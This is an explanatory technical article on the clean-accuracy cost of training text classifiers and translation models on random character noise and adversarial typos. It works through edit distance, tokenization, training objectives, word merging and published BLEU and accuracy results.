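# The clean-accuracy cost of training text models on character noise and adversarial edits

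## Clean accuracy, character noise and two ways of training

Programs that classify, translate or generate text usually learn from edited prose such as news, encyclopedia articles and transcripts of talks, but their users make typing errors. A person reading "wahle" in a sentence about the sea recognizes the word at once, whereas a model that was never trained on that string may change its answer. One remedy is to add misspellings to the training text. Random-noise training corrupts the text by chance, without using the model. Adversarial training searches for the misspellings that most increase the current model's error. With either method, part of the training text is unlike anything a careful writer would produce, and the model may do worse on correctly spelled text.

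Studies disagree about how much training on character noise lowers clean accuracy. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) read the early translation studies as showing that such training damages results on clean text. Later work, including their own, often reports almost no loss. Clean text here means input as it appears in the original dataset, with no edits added. The Reddit posts in one of their tests therefore count as clean despite their non-standard spellings.

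### Character edits and edit distance

Character noise changes letters inside words. Karpukhin and colleagues use four edits and show each on the word "whale".

| Edit | What happens | "whale" becomes | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | one character drops out | whle | 1 |
| Insertion | a random character appears at a random position | wxhale | 1 |
| Substitution | a random character replaces another | whalz | 1 |
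| Swap | two neighbouring characters change places | wahle | 2 |

The last column gives the edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" and at distance 2 from "Haloo". A swap is not one of these operations, so it counts as two edits. A rule that allows one edit per sentence therefore excludes swaps, which *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) describes as common in fast typing.

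Two papers that both report "swap noise" may have trained on text of quite different difficulty, because they can use different swapping procedures. Belinkov and Bisk never move the first or last letter of a word, so their swap skips words of fewer than four letters. In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts Makes Decoder-based Language Models Robust*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) swap any two letters, however far apart, and get "cerorded" from "recorded". In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) go through a word from left to right and swap at each position with a fixed probability, so one letter can move several places.

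### What a typo does to the model's input

Most current language models process text as pieces from a fixed vocabulary rather than as letters. A subword tokenizer splits the text into these pieces, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. A frequent word is usually one piece and a rare word several. A typo can break a single-piece word into several pieces. In an example from Kojima and colleagues, "apple" is one piece, but "applle" becomes "app", "l" and "le". With the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, "usually" is one piece, but "usuylly" becomes "us", "uy" and "lly". A typo can also change the pieces without changing their number. "Musicians" splits into "Mus" and "icians", and "Musicins" into "Music" and "ins".

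A small change to a text can greatly change what the model receives. Slightly altering one pixel of a photograph barely changes the numbers that reach an image model, but one wrong letter replaces a vector with several others, which lengthens the input and shifts the position of everything after it. Tang, Xia and colleagues measured this growth for BERT, a widely used text encoder, in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026). At the heaviest of their four typo settings, BERT's input grew by 29.8% on film reviews and 29.1% on sentence pairs. The effect depends on the vocabulary. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, those that keep whole words as single pieces tended to be more vulnerable to noise than those that use smaller pieces, since one changed character can break up a familiar word.

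Typos also affect models that read characters directly instead of using a tokenizer. The translation model of Karpukhin and colleagues represents each word using filters that match short runs of letters, and a typo breaks those runs.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the cost

Clean accuracy is a model's score on clean test text. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples the model gets right under a stated attack or a stated set of allowed edits. For character edits, a natural set is $S_k(x)$, every string within edit distance *k* of the input $x$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that for a 100-character sentence and an alphabet of 27 (the letters and the space), one edit allows at most 5,628 strings, and two edits raise the bound to about 32 million. Researchers usually run an attack that searches for a string the model gets wrong, rather than checking them all, and count the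 examples that survive. This gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy over the whole set, because a better attack might find more errors.

Many papers report the attack success rate instead: the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turns into errors. The two are linked by

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

The attack success rate alone does not measure accuracy on clean text. A model with 90% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 60% has a robust accuracy of 36%, as does a model with 80% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 55%. The second model has the lower attack success rate, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower.

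The clean-accuracy cost is the difference

$$\text{cost} = A(\theta_{\text{normal}}) - A(\theta_{\text{noise}}),$$

where $A$ is the score on clean test text, $\theta_{\text{normal}}$ stands for the parameters of the normally trained model and $\theta_{\text{noise}}$ for those of the model that trained on noise or adversarial edits. If the scores are 92.0 and 91.4, the cost is 0.6 points. A negative cost is a gain.

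This subtraction measures the effect of the noise only if the two models share everything else, including architecture, starting point, data, number of updates and learning rate. For their translation experiments, Heigold and colleagues continued training on noisy text by transfer learning, so the resulting model differed from its baseline in the extra training as well as the noise. Kojima and colleagues trained finished language models for 1,000 further steps, and the exact baseline would be the same model after 1,000 steps on the same text without the edits. The rule for choosing the final model also matters, because the model with the best average of clean and noisy scores may not be the best on clean text. Karpukhin and colleagues left their validation data clean, whereas Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, who trained models to find names in text, stopped training according to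 the average of the clean and noisy development scores. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so a drop of a few tenths of a point, measured from one run of each model, may be due to chance alone.

Translation needs another score, because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed an automatic measure as a quick substitute for human judges. BLEU compares the word sequences in the system's output with those in a human reference translation, typically for sequences of up to four words, as the survey page *N-Gram Matching Metrics* notes:

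$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The factor $B$ penalises short outputs. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, for a reference of $r$ words and an output of $c$ words. Take the reference "the whale swam past the boat" and the output "the whale swam past a boat". The matches are 5 of 6 single words, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 quadruples, which gives a BLEU of about 54. In practice, one pools the counts over a whole test set. Here one wrong word in six lowers BLEU by 46 points, so a drop of 0.5 in clean BLEU is not directly comparable to a drop of 0.5 in accuracy.

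### Three meanings of the noise rate

Training on "10% noise" may mean adding noise to 10% of the characters, words or training examples. Heigold and colleagues set a probability per character when they replace letters at random. For translation, they also leave 50% of the training sentences entirely clean and spread their noise over the rest. Karpukhin and colleagues draw once per word, leaving the word clean with probability 60% and applying each of the four edits with probability 10%. Kojima and colleagues leave half of their documents clean. For each of the others, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability of editing each word.

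The conversion is short if the edits are independent. When each character changes with probability $p$, a word of $n$ letters changes with probability

$$q = 1-(1-p)^n,$$

and a sentence of $m$ words contains at least one changed word with probability $1-(1-q)^m$. With $p$ = 10% and six-letter words, $q$ is 47%, in line with the rule of thumb of Heigold and colleagues that 10% of characters means one typo in every second word. The training corpora of Belinkov and Bisk average 17 to 22 words a sentence. At 20 words, the chance that a sentence escapes every edit is about three in a million. One and the same setting is thus 10% noise by characters, 47% by words and practically 100% by examples.

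The table shows this arithmetic for four training recipes, again assuming six-letter words and 20-word sentences. The figures are averages over all the training text, including the clean parts.

| Recipe | Edits per 100 characters | Words edited | Examples with any edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each character with probability 10% | 10 | 47% | almost all |
| Edit each word with probability 40% | 6.7 | 40% | almost all |
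| Use each sentence twice, once clean and once with 10% character noise | about 5 | about 24% | 50% |
| Leave half the documents clean, edit words in the rest at a random rate | 4.2 | 25% | 50% |

In the second row, the mixture of Karpukhin and colleagues, "60% clean" refers to words, not sentences. A 20-word sentence stays fully clean with probability $0.6^{20}$, about 0.004%. Even if a quarter of its words were exempt from noise, as one-character tokens are, the probability would be below 0.1%. Karpukhin and colleagues' model is therefore hardly ever trained on a clean sentence, while the models in the last two rows are trained on clean sentences half of the time.

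Real misspellings do not follow the formula, since people make several errors in one word and none in the next. On a German news corpus, Namysl and colleagues estimated that two collections of human misspellings affected almost the same share of characters (8.3% and 8.0%) but 26.5% and 45.5% of the words. Converting between character and word error rates is therefore safe only when one knows how the errors cluster.

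### Three training objectives

Training means choosing the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that a number called the loss becomes small. Ordinary training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The pair $(x,y)$ is an input and its correct label or translation, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is large when the model gives $y$ a low probability. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs from $\mathcal{D}$, in practice taken over the training set.

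Random-noise training adds the loss on a corrupted copy. In the form that Namysl and colleagues use, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\big],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly edited version of $x$ and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the noisy copy counts. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary training. With $\alpha=1$ clean and noisy text count equally, and in general the noisy copy carries a share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the weight, so $\alpha=5$ puts 83% of it on corrupted text. The label $y$ stays the same for both copies. This presupposes that a person could still infer the right answer from the edited text, which Namysl and colleagues assume to hold up to roughly 20% wrong characters.

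Karpukhin and colleagues omit the clean loss and minimise only $L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)$, drawing a new random $\tilde{x}$ each time an example is used. The model still sees clean words, because the noise leaves 60% of words unchanged. Other methods keep the clean loss and replace the noisy one with a penalty for giving different predictions on $x$ and its edited version, as in the TRADES objective for adversarial training.

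Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search for the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it for images as a minimum over models of a maximum over small changes $\delta$ to the pixels. Letters do not add like pixel values, so for text the maximum runs over the strings within $k$ edits, the set that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use to define their attack:

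$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in S_k(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Each training step has two parts. With $\theta$ fixed, an attack searches $S_k(x)$ for the string $x'$ with the highest loss. The training algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on that string. Each step needs a new search because the updated model has different weaknesses. For images, the search follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, and trying all 32 million two-edit strings would take too much computation, so attacks on text only approximate the maximum in the formula. The attack of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, for example, picks the most damaging single-character edit, keeps it, and looks for the next.

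Suppose a sentence has 5,628 one-edit variants, of which 20 fool the model with a loss of 3.0 and the others all have a loss of 0.1. The average loss on a random edit is then 0.11, so random-noise training has almost nothing to correct. The worst-case loss is 3.0, and adversarial training bases its whole update on one of those 20 variants. The original sentence also belongs to $S_k(x)$, at distance zero, so the worst-case loss can never fall below the clean loss. But the formula has no separate clean term, so the model trains on the clean sentence only when no edit within the limit has a higher loss.

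## Why training on corrupted text can lower clean accuracy

Any drop in clean accuracy is a side effect of training on random noise or adversarial edits, since neither method rewards mistakes on clean text. It can happen in four ways. Edits can turn one word into another (merging), after which no model can tell from the string alone which word the writer meant. The training text may contain too few correct spellings for the model to handle them well. The model may be too small to learn the clean words along with all their misspellings. Further training may also overwrite part of what a model learned earlier from a large body of clean text. These causes need different remedies. A larger model can't distinguish two words that have become identical, and extra clean sentences help little if the model is too small to learn them.

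### Merging under random edits

Of the four, merging is the one that a short calculation can isolate, because it would remain even with unlimited data and an ideal model. Take a text that consists of a single word. Let $P(w,y)$ be how often the word $w$ occurs with the label $y$, and let $Q(s\mid w)$ be the probability that the noise turns $w$ into the string $s$. The model receives $s$, not $w$. At that string, label $y$ has the total weight

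$$W(y\mid s)=\sum_{w}P(w,y)\,Q(s\mid w),$$

and the best prediction is the label with the most weight. Spelling correctors use the same arithmetic. The program of Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990) ranks the possible corrections of a typo by multiplying each word's frequency by the probability of that typo given the word, an approach known as the noisy channel. A classifier needs only the label, so it adds these products up over all the words that share one.

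Now separate the word $s$ itself from the rest of the sum. If $s$ as a real word always has the label $y$, another label $y'$ wins at that string only when

$$\sum_{w\neq s}P(w,y')\,Q(s\mid w)\;>\;P(s)\,Q(s\mid s)+\sum_{w\neq s}P(w,y)\,Q(s\mid w).$$

Clean accuracy falls only where corrupted versions of words with the other label outweigh the intact word together with any corrupted words that share its label.

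Suppose a language has two words: "happy", which is always positive, and "sappy", which is always negative and occurs one ninth as often. The recipe of Karpukhin and colleagues leaves 60% of words clean and makes a random substitution in 10%. A five-letter word has 125 possible substitutions (5 positions times 25 new letters), so "happy" becomes "sappy" with probability 0.1/125, or 0.08%. Out of 10,000 words, the 9,000 cases of "happy" produce about 7 false cases of "sappy", while 600 of the 1,000 real cases of "sappy" stay intact. Only about 1.2% of the occurrences of "sappy" in training are corrupted "happy", so the best label for "sappy" is still negative and clean accuracy stays at 100%.

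The label would change only if "happy" were 750 times as common as "sappy". This threshold depends on the edit, because an edit with few possible results produces any particular neighbour more often. The table gives the threshold for a five-letter word under the same recipe, with each kind of edit at 10%.

| Edit | Possible results | Example | How many times as common the corrupted word must be |
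|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4 | trial → trail | 24 |
| Deletion | 5 | there → here | 30 |
| Substitution | 125 | happy → sappy | 750 |
| Insertion | 156 | price → prince | 936 |

Heavier noise lowers these thresholds. If every word either stays clean or gets a substitution, the label of "sappy" flips once fewer than about 7% of words stay clean. If no word stays clean, "sappy" appears in training only as a corrupted "happy" and "happy" only as a corrupted "sappy", so the best predictor for the noisy text gets both clean words wrong.

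A model loses confidence well before it loses accuracy. At "sappy" the ideal model now gives the negative label 98.8% instead of 100%. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, derived the same kind of dilution for models that predict the next word. Their noise replaces a whole word, with probability $\gamma$, by one drawn at random according to word frequency. If the model looks back one word, its learned prediction becomes

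$$p_\gamma(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=(1-\gamma)\,p(x_t\mid x_{t-1})+\gamma\,p(x_t),$$

a mixture of the true prediction and the word's overall frequency. With unlimited data this mixture could only be worse on clean text. With real data it was better. On the Text8 corpus, perplexity on clean test text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 123.6 to 111.3, because the mixture also keeps the model from trusting word pairs that it has met only once or twice.

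A typo sometimes produces another real word. Ingels (1996), in *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*, reports that Peterson (1986) generated all 205 million single typos of a list of 369,546 words and found that 0.5% of them were other words on the list. Weighted by how often people use each word, the figure rose to as much as 16%, because short, common words have the most other words one typo away. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, made random letter errors in words that text-recognition software had misread. In English, 5% to 22% of these errors formed another real word, depending on the software and the kind of document. In German, 3% to 5% did.

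These percentages overstate the danger to clean accuracy. *How Difficult is it to Develop a Perfect Spell-checker?* defines a word's real-word error probability as the sum of its chances of turning into each other word in the dictionary. That sum describes the word that gets corrupted, but the inequality above depends on how often corruption produces a given string, compared with how often that string occurs as the real word, and on whether the two cases have different labels. The words most at risk are rare words with very common neighbours and words in languages such as French, where people's natural errors are often real words.

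### Merging under a worst-case adversary

If an adversary can substitute one letter per word, $S_1(\text{happy})$ contains "sappy" and $S_1(\text{sappy})$ contains "happy". A model that labels both words correctly then has 100% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, because the adversary can always turn one word into the other. A model that labels both words positive gets 90% on both clean and attacked text. Adversarial training favors the second model, which lowers clean accuracy by ten points. Under random noise, the edit was rare enough that labeling "sappy" correctly was still the best choice. The adversary makes the edit every time, so the best label depends only on the 9-to-1 ratio of the words.

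*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) represents this conflict as a graph. Every example is a node, and an edge joins two examples of different classes if allowed edits can turn both into the same input. The model's probabilities for the two labels sum to 1 at that shared input, so the worst-case probabilities it gives the two correct labels sum to at most 1. In the constructed language, the smallest possible worst-case loss is the minimum of $-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q)$, which lies at $q=0.9$. A model that reaches this minimum gives both words a 90% probability of being positive, and no amount of data or computation can lower the worst-case loss further.

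Some edges in this graph need not lower clean accuracy. If a swap counts as two edits, "trail" and "trial" are two edits apart, and deleting the "a" from either gives "tril". No model can label "tril" correctly for both words, but a model can still label both correctly spelled words correctly. A model that is robust to $k$ edits must give the same label to words within $k$ edits of each other. Words between $k+1$ and $2k$ edits apart conflict only at the strings between them. Even so, adversarial training does little to keep the rarer of two such words correct, because once the model mislabels the string in the middle for that word, labeling the clean word correctly no longer lowers the worst-case loss.

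The same geometry applies to numeric inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes of size $r$. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, construct cases where a slightly larger radius makes the most accurate and the most robust classifier disagree on half of all inputs. For text, the radius cannot be smaller than one character, which can already be large enough to make accuracy and robustness conflict.

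### What context changes

Real inputs are sentences, and the words around a typo usually reveal it. Ingels cites a user of a car database who asked for the price of a Volvo "from the rear 1988". "Rear" is a real word, but the number after it makes "year" the obvious reading. To account for context, we can replace each word's overall frequency in the formula for $W$ with its frequency in that context. If "sappy" is 50 times as likely as "happy" before "melodrama", corrupted cases of "happy" make up about 0.003% of the occurrences of "sappy" there, instead of 1.2%.

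Context can also count against a rare word. "Happy" might be a thousand times as likely as "sappy" before "birthday". That ratio is above the threshold of 750, so the best predictor would treat a deliberate "sappy birthday" as a typo. The loss is small, because the deliberate phrase occurs about once for every thousand uses of "happy birthday". A sentence's label also seldom depends on one word, and a reviewer who calls a film sappy tends to have other complaints.

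Context helps against an adversary if the attack leaves it intact. When the adversary can make one edit per sentence, robustness forces a clean error only if two whole sentences differ by one letter and have different labels. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives such a pair from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Tom refused to turn on his friend" contradicts a sentence in which Tom testified against John, but the contradiction disappears if "Tom" is changed to "Tim". When the adversary can put a typo in every word, it can corrupt the context too. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) counts 431,842,320 variants of "the movie was miserable" when each word may contain one typo and must keep its first and last letters.

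### Stability and fidelity

Jones and colleagues merge words on purpose, which makes it possible to measure how much clean accuracy merging loses. Their method sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters and replaces each word with a single token for its cluster before the text reaches the classifier. A typo goes to the cluster of the most frequent word that could have produced it. The classifier can no longer distinguish words in the same cluster, so an attacker gains nothing by turning one into another.

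Two scores describe the bargain for a clustering $C$. Stability measures how few different tokens the typos of a word can lead to:

$$\text{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|.$$

Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the relative frequency of the word $w_i$, and $B_\pi(w_i)$ is the set of tokens that its allowed typos can produce. The best possible value is −1, when every typo of every word leads to one token. Fidelity measures how much of each word's identity the token preserves:

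$$\text{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert \vec v_i-\vec\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2.$$

The vector $\vec v_i$ has a 1 in the position of word $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $\vec\mu_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's cluster. Fidelity is 0 when every word has its own token.

If the first letters of "happy" and "sappy" can change, giving the words separate tokens yields a stability of −2 and a fidelity of 0. A shared token yields a stability of −1 and a fidelity of −0.18. Merging two words that make up shares $p$ and $1-p$ of the text lowers fidelity by $2p(1-p)$, so the loss is largest when the words are equally common and small when one of them is rare. Jones and colleagues look for the clustering with the highest $\gamma\,\text{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$. With their $\gamma=0.3$, the shared token scores −0.75 and separate tokens score −1.40. Separate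 tokens would score higher only if $\gamma$ were above 0.85.

The table shows average results for BERT on six English classification tasks. For the first two systems, the last column is accuracy under a limited search for typos, so their true robust accuracy may be lower. For the clusters, the last column is exact robust accuracy, because each sentence has few enough encodings to check them all.

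| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| Training data plus four random-typo copies of each example | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Clusters that balance stability and fidelity | 76.1 | 71.3 |
| Clusters with the highest stability | 72.7 | 70.0 |

Deliberate merging lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points, and merging as much as possible lowered it by 13.5. The method replaces each word with the most frequent word in its cluster. In Nguyen and Chen's example, a sentence about a game-show host, "host" becomes "heart" and "minor" becomes "mother". Because BERT learned from ordinary prose, some of the drop may come from the strangeness of such sentences rather than from lost distinctions.

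The method also ignores context. Jones and colleagues consider encodings that use context promising, and Nguyen and Chen built a preprocessor that uses it. It uses the two neighbouring words to choose among the words within one edit of the input, so "host" can stay "host". BERT did better with this preprocessor than with the cluster method at various levels of noise.

Training on the random-typo copies lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, and the calculation for random edits suggests that merging is an unlikely reason. The loss was also uneven, at 7.6 points on RTE and between 1.2 and 3.4 on the other five tasks. Some other mechanism has to explain most of the loss.

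### Too few correct spellings

The weight $W$ at a string that never occurs in training is zero for every label, so the training data don't determine the model's answer there. If the noise edits every word, most correct spellings never occur in training. For example, if "usually" is always misspelled so that a subword tokenizer splits it into "us", "uy" and "lly", the vector for the whole word receives no updates, and the layers above it adapt to the fragments.

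If this explanation is right, the loss in clean accuracy should grow with the share of edited text and disappear when enough clean text is added back. *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness* (2021) tested the extreme case by training English–French translation models on fully noisy data. At the lowest of five noise levels, the model scored 1.5 points lower on the clean test set than a model trained on clean data. The gap was 5.2 points at the middle level and 19.8 points at the highest. A version that also used images and learned to correct the errors in its input lost 15.5 points at the highest level. It may have lost less because correcting errors makes a model produce the proper spellings, although the images may have helped too.

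By contrast, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports no measurable loss of clean accuracy from fine-tuning with noise in Portuguese and English. Half of the training items had random noise, and the rest kept their correct spellings. Averaged over three training runs, clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher in both languages than with the same recipe without noise, though the intervals include zero. Accuracy on noisy text rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English.

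It is still unclear whether a model needs to train on clean sentences or only on clean words to stay accurate on clean text. The recipe of Karpukhin and colleagues can help answer this because it leaves many clean words but almost no clean sentences. If clean words are enough, their recipe should lower clean accuracy only a little. If the model needs whole clean sentences, their recipe should lower it about as much as one that edits all the text.

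### Limited capacity and overwriting

Training on noisy text gives a model many more spellings of each word to learn. By Peterson's count, a word of $n$ letters has $57n+27$ possible single typos, or 312 for a five-letter word, and the model has to connect all of them to one meaning. A small model may manage this only by losing precision elsewhere, and some small models collapse under adversarial training.

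A model limited by its capacity has poor accuracy even on its clean training text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives an example of such low training accuracy, with edits to whole words instead of letters. It trained a convolutional network on film reviews to lower an upper bound on the loss over all allowed substitutions. Clean test accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% after normal training. Accuracy on the clean training reviews was only 86%, lower than the normal model's accuracy on unseen reviews. The cause need not be the model's size, because the paper suggests that better optimization or a tighter bound could raise the training accuracy. Training against a loose bound is harder than training against the real adversary.

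*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that noise hurt larger models less on classification and translation but more on question answering. The question answering result is evidence against limited capacity as the usual cause, since larger models should then always lose less accuracy. The paper tested wrong labels and grammatical errors as well as typos, and the typos mostly raised accuracy.

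Overwriting can lower clean accuracy only in models already trained on other text. Fine-tuning on noisy text changes parameters that also store facts and skills the noisy text never exercises, and the training loss does not penalize losing them. This is a serious candidate explanation for large language models, which learn a great deal in pretraining. If it is correct, the drop in clean accuracy should grow with the number of updates and the learning rate, and it should appear on tasks unrelated to spelling.

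### How to tell the four apart

| Source of the cost | Where the errors appear | What should remove the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Clean inputs a few letters away from an input with another label | Fewer allowed edits, or context that the edits leave intact |
| Too few correct spellings | Correctly spelled text in general | Clean copies added beside the noisy ones |
| Limited capacity | Clean training text as well as clean test text | A larger model |
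| Overwriting | Skills and facts that the noisy text does not exercise | Fewer updates, a lower learning rate or a penalty for leaving the original model |

If adding clean copies of the corrupted examples restores a pretrained model's accuracy, the original loss could have come from overwriting what the model learned in pretraining or from training on too few correct spellings, since clean copies help with both. Training the same architecture from random starting values separates these explanations, because such a model has no earlier learning to overwrite. If the original pretrained model loses as much accuracy after the same number of steps on unedited text, the loss comes from the extra training rather than the noise.

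Merging is the hardest to detect on an ordinary test set, which may contain hardly any pairs like "Tom" and "Tim". Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested for it directly at the word level in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained models on natural language inference while randomly replacing words with synonyms, then tested them by swapping single words for their opposites, which should usually change the answer. The normally trained RoBERTa, a text encoder closely related to BERT, wrongly kept its answer in 56% of cases, compared with 67% for the robustly trained one. For BERT the figure rose from 57% to 63%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points for RoBERTa but only 0.2 for BERT, so BERT became noticeably worse at telling opposite sentences apart with almost no drop in clean accuracy.

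## How the cost varies with the kind and amount of noise

Random-noise training affected clean BLEU very differently in two translation studies. Belinkov and Bisk corrupted the entire training set and lost up to 13.8 points, while Karpukhin and colleagues edited 40% of the words and never lost more than 0.7. Too much noise can't be the whole explanation for the larger loss, because the kind of noise that caused it also changed about 40% of the words.

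### Replacing the entire training set

Belinkov and Bisk trained models to translate transcripts of TED talks into English from French, German and Czech, using 235,000, 210,000 and 122,000 sentence pairs respectively. Their network, a character CNN, computes a vector for each source word by sliding 1,000 filters, each six characters wide, along the word and keeping each filter's strongest response. Recurrent layers then process these vectors in order and generate the translation word by word. For each kind of noise, Belinkov and Bisk trained on a single corrupted copy of the source sentences in place of the original, so every pass through the data (an epoch) had the same misspellings in the same places.

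Four of their five kinds of noise are artificial:

- swapping two neighbouring inner letters in every word of four or more letters
- shuffling all the inner letters of those words
- shuffling all the letters of every word
- replacing one letter in every word with a neighbour on the keyboard

The fifth kind, natural errors, consists of human mistakes collected from French Wikipedia edits, German Wikipedia edits and learners' texts, and Czech essays by non-native speakers. Belinkov and Bisk replaced each training word that had a recorded misspelling with that misspelling, choosing at random if there were several. For the mixtures, they picked one kind of noise at random for each sentence.

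The table shows BLEU on the clean test text. The last column is the clean-accuracy cost averaged over the three languages.

| Noise in the training text | French | German | Czech | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 34.79 | 25.99 | |
| Inner letters shuffled | 42.46 | 34.32 | 23.81 | 0.9 |
| All letters shuffled | 39.53 | 33.65 | 23.44 | 2.2 |
| Inner letters swapped | 39.01 | 32.66 | 24.22 | 2.5 |
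| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 32.87 | 23.15 | 2.9 |
| All letters shuffled, or keyboard typos | 39.23 | 32.03 | 21.46 | 3.5 |
| All letters shuffled, or natural errors | 36.86 | 32.37 | 20.59 | 4.5 |
| All letters shuffled, keyboard typos, or natural errors | 36.97 | 31.29 | 21.30 | 4.6 |
| Keyboard typos, or natural errors | 38.47 | 30.39 | 19.55 | 5.0 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 25.79 | 18.04 | 10.2 |

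Training on natural errors lowered clean scores by 13.8 points in French, 9.0 in German and 8.0 in Czech. Keyboard typos lowered them by 4.1, 1.9 and 2.8 points, shuffled inner letters by only 0.1, 0.5 and 2.2, and the three-way mixture by 5.6, 3.5 and 4.7. The test sets hold only 800 to 1,400 sentences, so differences of a few tenths mean little, but chance can't account for drops of 8 to 14 points. The number of edited words can't explain them either, because keyboard typos alter every word, whereas the recorded natural errors cover 40% of the words in the French training text, 37% in the German and 46% in the Czech.

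The distribution of the errors over the vocabulary seems to matter more. In the training text, words with a recorded misspelling are always misspelled, and all other words are left correct. For about 40% of the running text, the correct spelling therefore never appears in training, unless it happens to be a misspelling of some other word. The French model scored 36.00 on test text with natural errors and 28.77 on clean text. The German model scored 34.59 and 25.79, and the Czech model 21.64 and 18.04. All three had learned the misspellings as normal spelling, so correct text was unfamiliar to them.

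These scores split the cost into two parts. In French, the normally trained model scores 42.54 on clean text, 6.5 points above the noise-trained model's 36.00 on misspelled text, so that part of the loss remains even when the test errors match the training errors. The noise-trained model loses another 7.2 points when the test text is spelled correctly. In German the split is 0.2 and 8.8, so nearly all of the cost comes from never having seen the correct forms. In Czech it is 4.4 and 3.6. Many of the French errors are wrong accents, homophones and verb endings, which often produce other French words, so merging may account for some of the 6.5 points. Intact occurrences of a word outnumbered its corrupted neighbours in the calculation for "happy" and "sappy", but there are no intact occurrences here.

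The French model trained on swapped letters scored 42.56 on swapped test text, and the normal model scored 42.54 on clean text. The corresponding German scores were 34.76 and 34.79. In these two languages, the swaps evidently removed no information that the models needed. The swap-trained models lost 3.5 points in French and 2.1 in German on clean text only because correct spelling was new to them.

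In French and German, shuffling all the inner letters of a word lowered clean accuracy less than swapping two of them, although shuffling looks harsher. A swap always turns "with" into "wtih", because the word has only one pair of inner letters. If the shuffle could return the original order, it would leave "with" intact half of the time and a five-letter word with distinct inner letters one time in six, so the model would still have seen many short words spelled correctly. In Czech, however, shuffling lowered accuracy slightly more than swapping.

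Keyboard typos also remove the correct spellings, yet they lower clean accuracy less than a third as much as natural errors do. A six-letter word has many possible keyboard typos, each of which keeps five of its letters in place, so together they still indicate the correct spelling. A word with recorded natural errors has only 2.5 to 2.7 of them on average, few enough for a model to memorize. Results from mixing the two kinds of noise fit this explanation. Replacing natural errors with keyboard typos in half of the French sentences reduced the drop from 13.8 to 4.1 points, although the training data still had no clean sentences and words with recorded errors never appeared in their correct form. The same change reduced the drop from 9.0 to 4.4 points in German and from 8.0 to 6.4 in Czech.

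### Editing 40% of the words at random

Karpukhin and colleagues used the same collection of TED talks and the same three source languages. In training, they edited 40% of the words, with new random edits in every epoch. For the noisy test, they used natural errors at the highest possible rate, which altered 39% of the German words, 54% of the French and 25% of the Czech.

| Source language | Clean BLEU, normal training | Clean BLEU, noise training | Cost | Noisy BLEU, normal training | Noisy BLEU, noise training |
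|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20 | 33.53 | 0.67 | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 39.61 | 39.94 | −0.33 | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 27.48 | 27.09 | 0.39 | 16.64 | 18.91 |

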